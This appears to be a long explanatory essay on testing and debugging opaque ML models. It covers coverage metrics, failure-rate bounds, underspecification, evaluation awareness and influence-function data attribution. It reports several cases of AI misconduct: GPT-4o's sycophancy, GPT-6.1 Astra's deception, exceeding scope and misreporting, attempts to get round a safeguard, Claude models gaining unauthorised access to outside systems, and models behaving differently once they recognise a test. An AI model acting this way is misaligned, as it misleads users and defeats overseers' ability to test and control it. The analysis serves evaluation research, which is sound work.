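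Researchers have proposed many refinements. One of the best known, by Yuan and colleagues, measures how widely each layer's outputs vary, without using thresholds. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tester has now checked more. Yuan and colleagues had suggested keeping only the tests that raise the score, but then the final score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the tester starts with +10 and −10, but 62.5 if the tester starts with +5 and −5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

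The two groups also disagree about how to tell whether a coverage measure works. Yuan and colleagues assumed that more diverse test sets should score higher, and judged the measures on that basis. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity is not the same as coverage. Researchers have no agreed ranking of good and bad test sets to check a measure against, so evaluating the measures runs into the oracle problem too.

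### Why covering a neuron checks so little

In the delivery function, each path corresponds to a rule that a programmer wrote. Every order of £50 or more takes the same path, so one correct result on that path is good evidence, but not proof, that the function handles the other orders correctly. If the programmer had typed £500 instead of £50, testing a £600 order and a £10 order would cover both paths and give correct results but miss the fault. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage, too, may be poorly correlated with finding defects.

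The tester chooses the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and it does not mark a boundary between two rules in the model. Above the threshold, the neuron's output still varies and affects the next layer. Its effect on the final answer depends on the outputs of hundreds or thousands of other neurons for the same input. One correct answer with a neuron active is therefore weak evidence that the model will correctly answer the next input that activates it.

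Counting neurons one at a time also ignores combinations. Pei and colleagues motivate their measure with an imaginary network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. Tests with an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together, so they could miss the fault. With 100 neurons, each either above or below its threshold, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. A few well-chosen inputs may cover every neuron once, but testing even a small fraction of the patterns is impossible. Many patterns will never occur in practice, and many of the rest may not matter, but a tester who does not know how the network works cannot tell which ones to try.

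### What a clean run of tests can show

A tester who has no useful way to divide up a model's behaviour can still sample it. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When no trial fails, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. This bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

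After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with about 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and it would fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

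The calculation requires no knowledge of the model, which makes it useful for an opaque system, but it does require a way to recognise failures. If a grader notices only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to 0.2% when the grader reports no failures in 3,000 trials. The trials also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle most of the others.

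The bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. It does not cover a new group of users, or a model that detects a test and behaves differently during it. A deliberate search for errors usually finds more failures per test than random sampling does, but a search that finds none does not give a failure rate, because its inputs do not represent normal use.

The same arithmetic applies to large commercial tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had tested the model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra made no attempt in the simulation to get round a safeguard called Auto-Review, a clear improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a 5% rate of such attempts. But even if each task was an independent opportunity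 for an attempt, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be about one in 18,000, or roughly 560 attempts in ten million tasks. The bound would be higher if only some of the tasks were likely to prompt an attempt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large sample does not help if the tester measures the wrong thing. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company missed the fault.

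The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

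OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. The automated evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Those given the new model seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its change in tone. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

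OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A better understanding of how the reward signals would interact might have prevented the problem, because OpenAI could have seen that changes that were harmless separately would be harmful together. Testing each change individually could not show this, much as testing the "nose" and "red" neurons one at a time cannot reveal a fault that needs both.

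Catching the problem before launch required much less understanding. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for that requirement. It could have used a simple metamorphic test, in which the tester asks the model to judge the same essay twice, once when the user claims to have written it and once when the user says a stranger did, and checks that the two verdicts are similar. This test would miss a model that praises every essay, and it would not check whether the model encourages impulsive decisions or anger, but it needs no access to the weights. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model.

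After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Nearly 17 months later, OpenAI cancelled a release over this kind of behaviour. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It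 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of how it reported what it had done. The older model gave OpenAI a standard for comparison. It can be hard to agree on an acceptable rate of deception, but it is easier to agree that a new model should not be more deceptive than the one it replaces.

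The two cases differ most clearly in what OpenAI chose to test and how much weight it gave the results. In 2025, it had no launch test for the fault and overruled the people who sensed it, whereas in 2026 it tested for the relevant behaviour and acted on the results. It could make the second decision without knowing why training had made the model more deceptive. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the models had different faults and OpenAI had by 2026 dealt with agents that exceeded their instructions in real systems, which gave it strong reasons to look for this behaviour. The faults were also common enough to show up in testing, which a fault that appears once in a million tasks probably would not be.

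A developer needs to understand a model better to fix it after a failed test than to withhold it. A test result can justify withholding the model, but it does not show which data or reward caused the behaviour, or how to remove the behaviour while keeping the improvements. OpenAI withheld the whole of GPT-6.1 Astra, including whatever progress the model had made at working alone.

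## Why a good test score may not carry over to use

GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI had thought to run, but a model can also pass all its developer's tests and then fail in use. Larger test samples would prevent some of these failures, but not all. Training can produce many models that have the same score but behave differently on new kinds of input. A language model may also behave differently when it classifies its situation as a test.

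### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features, and the correct answer always equals x₁. In the training data, the two features are identical, so the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 all give a perfect score on the training data and on a held-out test of any size, because the test examples come from the same source and their two features are also identical.

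In use, the features become independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's error is now w₂(x₂ − x₁), so its mean squared error is 2w₂². That is 0 if w₂ is 0, 0.5 if w₂ is 0.5, and 2 if w₂ is 1. Always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of 1, so the model with w₂ = 1 does worse than a constant guess despite its perfect test score.

Nothing in gradient descent favors the right model. In the earlier two-weight example, every step changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays fixed. The random seed, which sets the starting weights, therefore determines how well the model works after the features separate. A run that starts at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, with an error of 0.18 in use. Swapping the starting values gives final weights of 0.3 and 0.7, with an error of 0.98.

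*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similarly good scores on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on the inputs they receive in use. One of them may work well there, but the developer can't rely on training to return that one.

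Even a model whose parameters are well understood can be underspecified. One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, case counts can be used to estimate only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 5% with the second. An epidemiologist who knows what D means can measure it in patients to find out which pair is right. The developer of a neural network usually doesn't know which outside measurement would do the same.

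### The 2020 retraining experiments

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same model several times, usually changing only the seed. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests for required behaviours that the held-out score does not measure. In some tests, they compared scores across groups, such as patients with different skin types. In others, they used data from a new source, or altered an input and compared the outputs for the original and altered versions, as in metamorphic testing.

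For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy ± the standard deviation between copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
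| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the spread in scores for ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large. The increase was much smaller for changes in brightness. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on the altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best held-out score would not have helped. Average scores also didn't show how often the copies disagreed. On the objects in unusual settings, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

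The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease scored similarly on the camera types used in training, but their scores varied more on a new type. For a model that classified skin conditions, chance could explain most of the variation within skin types. Only one skin type showed a difference that looked systematic (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

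For language, they trained BERT, a text model with 340 million weights, from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone identified by occupation, and measured the correlation between the model's choices and the real share of women in that occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. More accurate models were not noticeably more or less biased.

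Changing the seed tests only a small part of what a developer could have done differently, so these experiments probably understate the problem. They also show that one model's result on a stress test may not hold for another model trained the same way.

### Shortcuts that the training data reward

A model can also fail in use because it learned exactly what improved its score on its data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and they sometimes based that judgment on information that was not in the photograph. The model therefore had to use the ink to get the best possible held-out score. In the clinic, though, the model is supposed to help with diagnosis before anyone has marked the lesion.

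The ink is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not in use. In the two-feature example, the model can rely on x₂, but doing so does not improve its predictions on the training data. Relying on the ink does improve them, so every run should learn to use it, and forcing the model to ignore it should lower the held-out score. When a shortcut is available but does not improve predictions, runs can differ in how much they use it, and a developer may be able to remove it without lowering the held-out score.

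One hospital model predicted kidney injury from patient records, relying partly on the time of day at which staff ordered blood tests, a habit that differs between hospitals. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times, two copies of the model trained with different random seeds changed their decisions, but mostly for different cases. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the times scored as well as the original on held-out data.

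Retraining with new seeds can help tell these problems apart, but it is not conclusive. If every run of the two-feature model started with both weights at 0, they would all end at 0.5 and 0.5. The shared error would look like a fault in the data, even though other weights would have fit the data equally well.

### Larger language models

BERT is small by current standards, and the evidence on whether larger models avoid the problem is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After diverging early in training, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones. A larger model's predictions may therefore depend less on the seed for ordinary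 text, but still depend on it where training examples are scarce.

The clearest evidence that the problem persists comes from safety behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models the same safety training. The particular harmful requests a model failed to refuse depended much more on its individual initial training run than on the data used in that run, although the overall failure rate depended strongly on the data. Testing one model may therefore give a fair idea of how often a retrained version will fail, but not of which requests it will fail to refuse. These models had only 1 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

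Fine-tuning can also make one behaviour consistent while another varies with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compared fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, changing only the seed. The model wrote its reasoning in Greek after every run, as intended, but it left out the requested answer line 10% of the time after one run and 41% after another. The runs' average scores also differed, so this is not a pure case of underspecification.

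### When a model recognises a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial story or a question with an obvious marking scheme. If it then behaves differently from how it would in use, the result will not carry over, even when the test covers the right behaviour.

Let q be the probability that the model takes a test for a test, and m the probability that it takes real use for a test. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate a when it thinks it is in a test and b when it does not. The measured rate is qa + (1 − q)b, and the rate in use is ma + (1 − m)b. If everything else is equal, the test understates the problem by

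(q − m)(b − a)

For example, if q is 0.8, m is 0.1, a is 1% and b is 6%, the test gives a rate of 2%, but the rate in use is 5.5%. The two rates are the same if the model cannot distinguish testing from use or behaves the same way in both. The rate in use is lower than the test rate if the model behaves worse when it classifies the situation as not real.

Researchers know more about q − m, the ability to tell tests from real use, than about b − a. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

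These figures are hard to interpret, partly because researchers have to find realistic examples of ordinary use. Li and colleagues found that every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. A difference in writing style could therefore be mistaken for an ability to recognise tests. Scores also depend on how the question is worded, and questions chosen because they worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. A model might also not answer honestly.

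Models rarely mention on their own that they might be in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. But a model may still recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it separately.

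The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, 2025) reports that changing the internal activity linked to test awareness in several open-weight models altered how they responded to harmful requests. A model may refuse more often to pass a test, or comply more readily because a test seems to have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on the answers.

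These findings may be compatible, because a model that no longer mentions being tested may still recognise the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the hints more often in tests, by 7.0%, and another by 65.3%. The researchers had trained this behaviour into the models, so the experiment shows that a hidden difference is possible, but not that it is common.

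According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

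In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they said. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

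The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output it had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1%.

Other experiments suggest that correcting the mistake would not have been enough. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The added evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped the model from following its original route. In the formula, a and b were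 both high and nearly equal over that range of evidence.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When Anthropic added a notice that access was forbidden, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A test that varied only realism would have missed the effect of the notice.

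Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. None of its security exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that could not be completed by permitted means. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real system. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise is designed to provoke misconduct.

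### Stress tests, ensembles and more varied data

A developer can run a stress test without looking inside the model, but has to know what to test. In the two-feature example, the single input (1, 0) distinguishes all the models with perfect scores. For a real network, nobody can list all the features that happened to occur together in training. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass others, since D'Amour and colleagues usually found little correlation between results on different tests. Knowing the model's internals could help by showing which features it relies on, and therefore which tests to write.

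An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models, needs no such knowledge. If one model has w₂ = 0 and another has w₂ = 1, their average behaves like a model with w₂ = 0.5, which has an error of 0.5 in use. That is better than picking one of the two at random, which gives an average error of 1, but worse than picking the right one. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may do worse than choosing a model carefully.

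Ensembles may be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The two models disagree only when x₁ and x₂ differ, so a disagreement marks an unfamiliar input. Like the comparisons in *DeepXplore*, this method works without knowing the correct answers but misses errors that all the models share. For language models, fine-tuning one base model with several seeds takes little compute but may not produce enough variety. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two copies from the same initial run failed on nearly the same requests (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for copies from different runs on the same data). A useful ensemble might therefore need several initial runs, which take the most compute.

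More varied training data can remove the ambiguity. Adding the input (1, 0) with the answer 1 to the two-feature data forces w₁ to be 1 and w₂ to be 0. For the skin-cancer model, a developer could add photographs of harmless lesions that also have ink around them. In both cases the developer must know which features to separate, but can learn this from a failure in use without examining any weights.

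Anthropic's experience suggests that more varied training can help even when the cause of a problem is unknown. Its investigation did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. But a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of alignment tasks, such as impossible ones that rewarded the model for stopping, averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. These scores also come from simulated scenarios, so they may not carry over to real use.

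Weak understanding also contributed to a bad decision about that model. Anthropic had early versions of some of these tasks while it was training Mythos 5 but left them out of the version it released. It suspected they made the model lazy, had little evidence that they helped, and was not confident it could predict their side effects. The released version had done slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

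### Making tests more realistic

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise without access to the model's internals. One method is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected judgements of realism after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family instead, which is difficult before a new model has any users.

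Adding realistic detail may also be the wrong way to keep models from recognizing a test. In experiments on open-weight models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A model could still recognize an office simulation with convincing emails as a test if nobody would ask an assistant to do the task. Anthropic describes a related problem in its own exercises, where a language model writes the messages from supposed humans, and the messages can sound like a model wrote them.

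The remedy that depends most on understanding the model is to change its internal activity during the test so that it behaves as if the situation were real. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This suggests that its ordinary test results had been too favourable, although suppressing the features might also have changed its behaviour in other ways.

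*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a more controlled experiment by Hua and colleagues. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity and found that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had built the difference into the model. Testers do not know how an ordinary model behaves in real use, and outsiders usually cannot adjust a commercial model's internals.

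## Tracing a fault to the training data or reward

When testers or users find a fault, the developer has to work out what caused it, or the same data or reward may produce it again in the next model. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a wrong result to the line of code that produced it. A trained model has no such line, but the developer may have records of training, including the training examples, the outputs the model wrote during reinforcement learning and the score each output received.

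### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that relied on such records. The company's models had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

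The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the Nerdy personality had a system prompt that called for "playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI would have expected the word to be more evenly spread if the model had picked up an internet fashion.

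The Nerdy prompt could explain some of the goblins, but not why they became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that its personality training was responsible. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Comparing outputs within a task matters because some tasks might both lead to mentions of creatures and earn high scores. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

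A slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each update made a word 1% more frequent, the word would be 175% more frequent after about 102 updates.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit had spread beyond that prompt, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This spread was harmless, but it resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on one task changes behaviour on others.

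Reused outputs may have spread the habit further. Developers can train a model to imitate outputs from reinforcement learning. If the reward has favoured outputs that mention goblins, those examples will mention goblins more often, and a model that imitates them will do so even more. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the two words. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were justified.

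OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that suppressed mentions of the creatures, and published a command that let users remove it.

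OpenAI traced this fault using usage logs, comparisons between outputs, and reward scores, without having to interpret any weights. A developer can therefore sometimes find the cause of a fault without knowing how the model works inside, which counts against the strongest version of the diagnosis. But this fault was unusually easy to trace, because a program can count goblins and most of them appeared under one setting. Deceptive answers would be harder to count because no single word marks them.

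Some parts of OpenAI's explanation are better supported than others. The audit shows directly that the reward favoured creatures. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other answers is that the two rates rose together. Repeating the training without the reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report doing this. It also does not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

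### The influence function

When developers have no word to search for, they need other methods, such as data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given output or behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible, since checking every example in a set of a million would take a million training runs.

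Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gives the influence of a training example on a test example as

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. ∇L(train) is the slope of the loss on the training example with respect to each of the model's weights. If the example counted for more in training, it would push the weights down this slope, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

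H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the same matrix of curvatures that determines when gradient descent becomes unstable. Multiplying the push by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far the weights move. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the weights move only a little before the loss on the other examples rises enough to stop them, but they move much further in directions where it is nearly flat.

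∇L(test) is the slope of the loss on the test example, and multiplying it by the change in the weights gives the change in that loss. A positive result means giving the training example more importance would make the model worse on the test example.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and always outputs w. The loss is (y − w)², and the answers in the ten training examples average 4, so training ends at w = 4. One of the ten has the answer 7, and the developer wants to know how it affects the loss on a test example with the answer 2.

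- The slope of the training example's loss is 2(4 − 7) = −6.
- The curvature of the average training loss is 2, so H⁻¹ is ½.
- The slope of the test loss is 2(4 − 2) = 4.

The influence, −4 × ½ × (−6) = 12, is the change in test loss per unit of extra importance. Each example has an importance of 1/10 in the average, so removing this one should change the test loss by about −12/10, or −1.2. Retraining on the other nine examples gives w = 3.67 and lowers the test loss from 4 to 2.78, a change of −1.22.

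The estimate is close because the model is simple enough that its loss has a single minimum, which training reaches. A large network may stop training somewhere that is not a minimum, and its loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Along a flat direction, the curvature is zero and has no inverse.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian is also far too big to compute. A model with 1 billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which would take about 2 million terabytes to store at two bytes each. Researchers therefore use approximations, and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) brings many of them together in one software library.

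The simplest approximation leaves out H and multiplies the two slopes directly. A more elaborate one, EK-FAC, builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the slopes at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion entries with two of about 17 million each. Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, it ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another.

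Other methods shorten the list of slopes. TRAK multiplies the slopes by random numbers to produce a much shorter list that roughly preserves how similar two examples are. A random mask keeps only the slopes for a randomly chosen subset of the weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes methods that save computation by using only the slopes for the small set of weights that LoRA adds during fine-tuning.

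Researchers can also estimate the influence of training examples without the formula. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) starts from a text the model wrote. It trains one copy of the model to make that text more likely and another to make it less likely, then measures the loss of each training example under both copies. It ranks the examples whose loss changes most as the most influential.

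### Checking the estimates by retraining

An influence estimate predicts how training on different data would change a model, so researchers can test it by retraining the model on that data. In a standard test, they remove a random 1% of the training examples, retrain the model and record its loss on a test example. They repeat this with many random subsets, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, where 1 means the method ordered them perfectly and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

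*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Their quality also depended on details such as the choice of test example. Because the reason for this fragility was still unclear, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and examined how researchers validate the estimates.

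Random variation between training runs is one reason validation is difficult. If a new seed changes the test loss as much as removing the examples does, even a perfect method will get a poor correlation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) dealt with this by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. It also computed the influence exactly instead of approximating it.

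MAGIC replays the recorded training run backwards. At each step, it calculates how giving an example slightly more importance would have changed the final result, then adds up these effects over the whole run. The later steps matter because they can shrink an example's effect. In the one-weight model that learns to triple its input, each step multiplied the distance from the right answer by 0.6. If an example pushes that model's weight by an extra 0.1, ten more steps shrink the push to about 0.0006. The classical formula doesn't account for when the model saw an example.

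For an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For a 2-billion-weight language model fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. These results are strong evidence that the basic idea works for deep networks and that much of the earlier error came from the approximations.

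The exact calculation becomes less accurate when researchers remove more data, such as 20% of the examples, because it adds up small individual effects and misses how they interact. It also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, which many standard procedures lack. Ilyas and Engstrom often avoided this problem by training for a few hundred steps first, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data from those steps.

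The computation required is a bigger obstacle. Each test example takes three to five times as much as the original training run. That was about 15 minutes on one chip for the small image classifier. A developer whose training run took 30 days would need 90 to 150 days on the same hardware to explain a single answer.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to explain many answers. One backward replay can measure a weighted mixture of answers, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The method replays a few well-chosen mixtures and estimates the influences on each answer from them. It did better than existing alternatives with the same number of replays, on both an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

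Liu and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy and speed on three language models. They trained each model further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss, and the time each method took to score 64 test passages on one chip. AdamW-influence, like MAGIC, follows an example's effect through the later steps of training, and its "sampled" version uses only a random selection of the weights.

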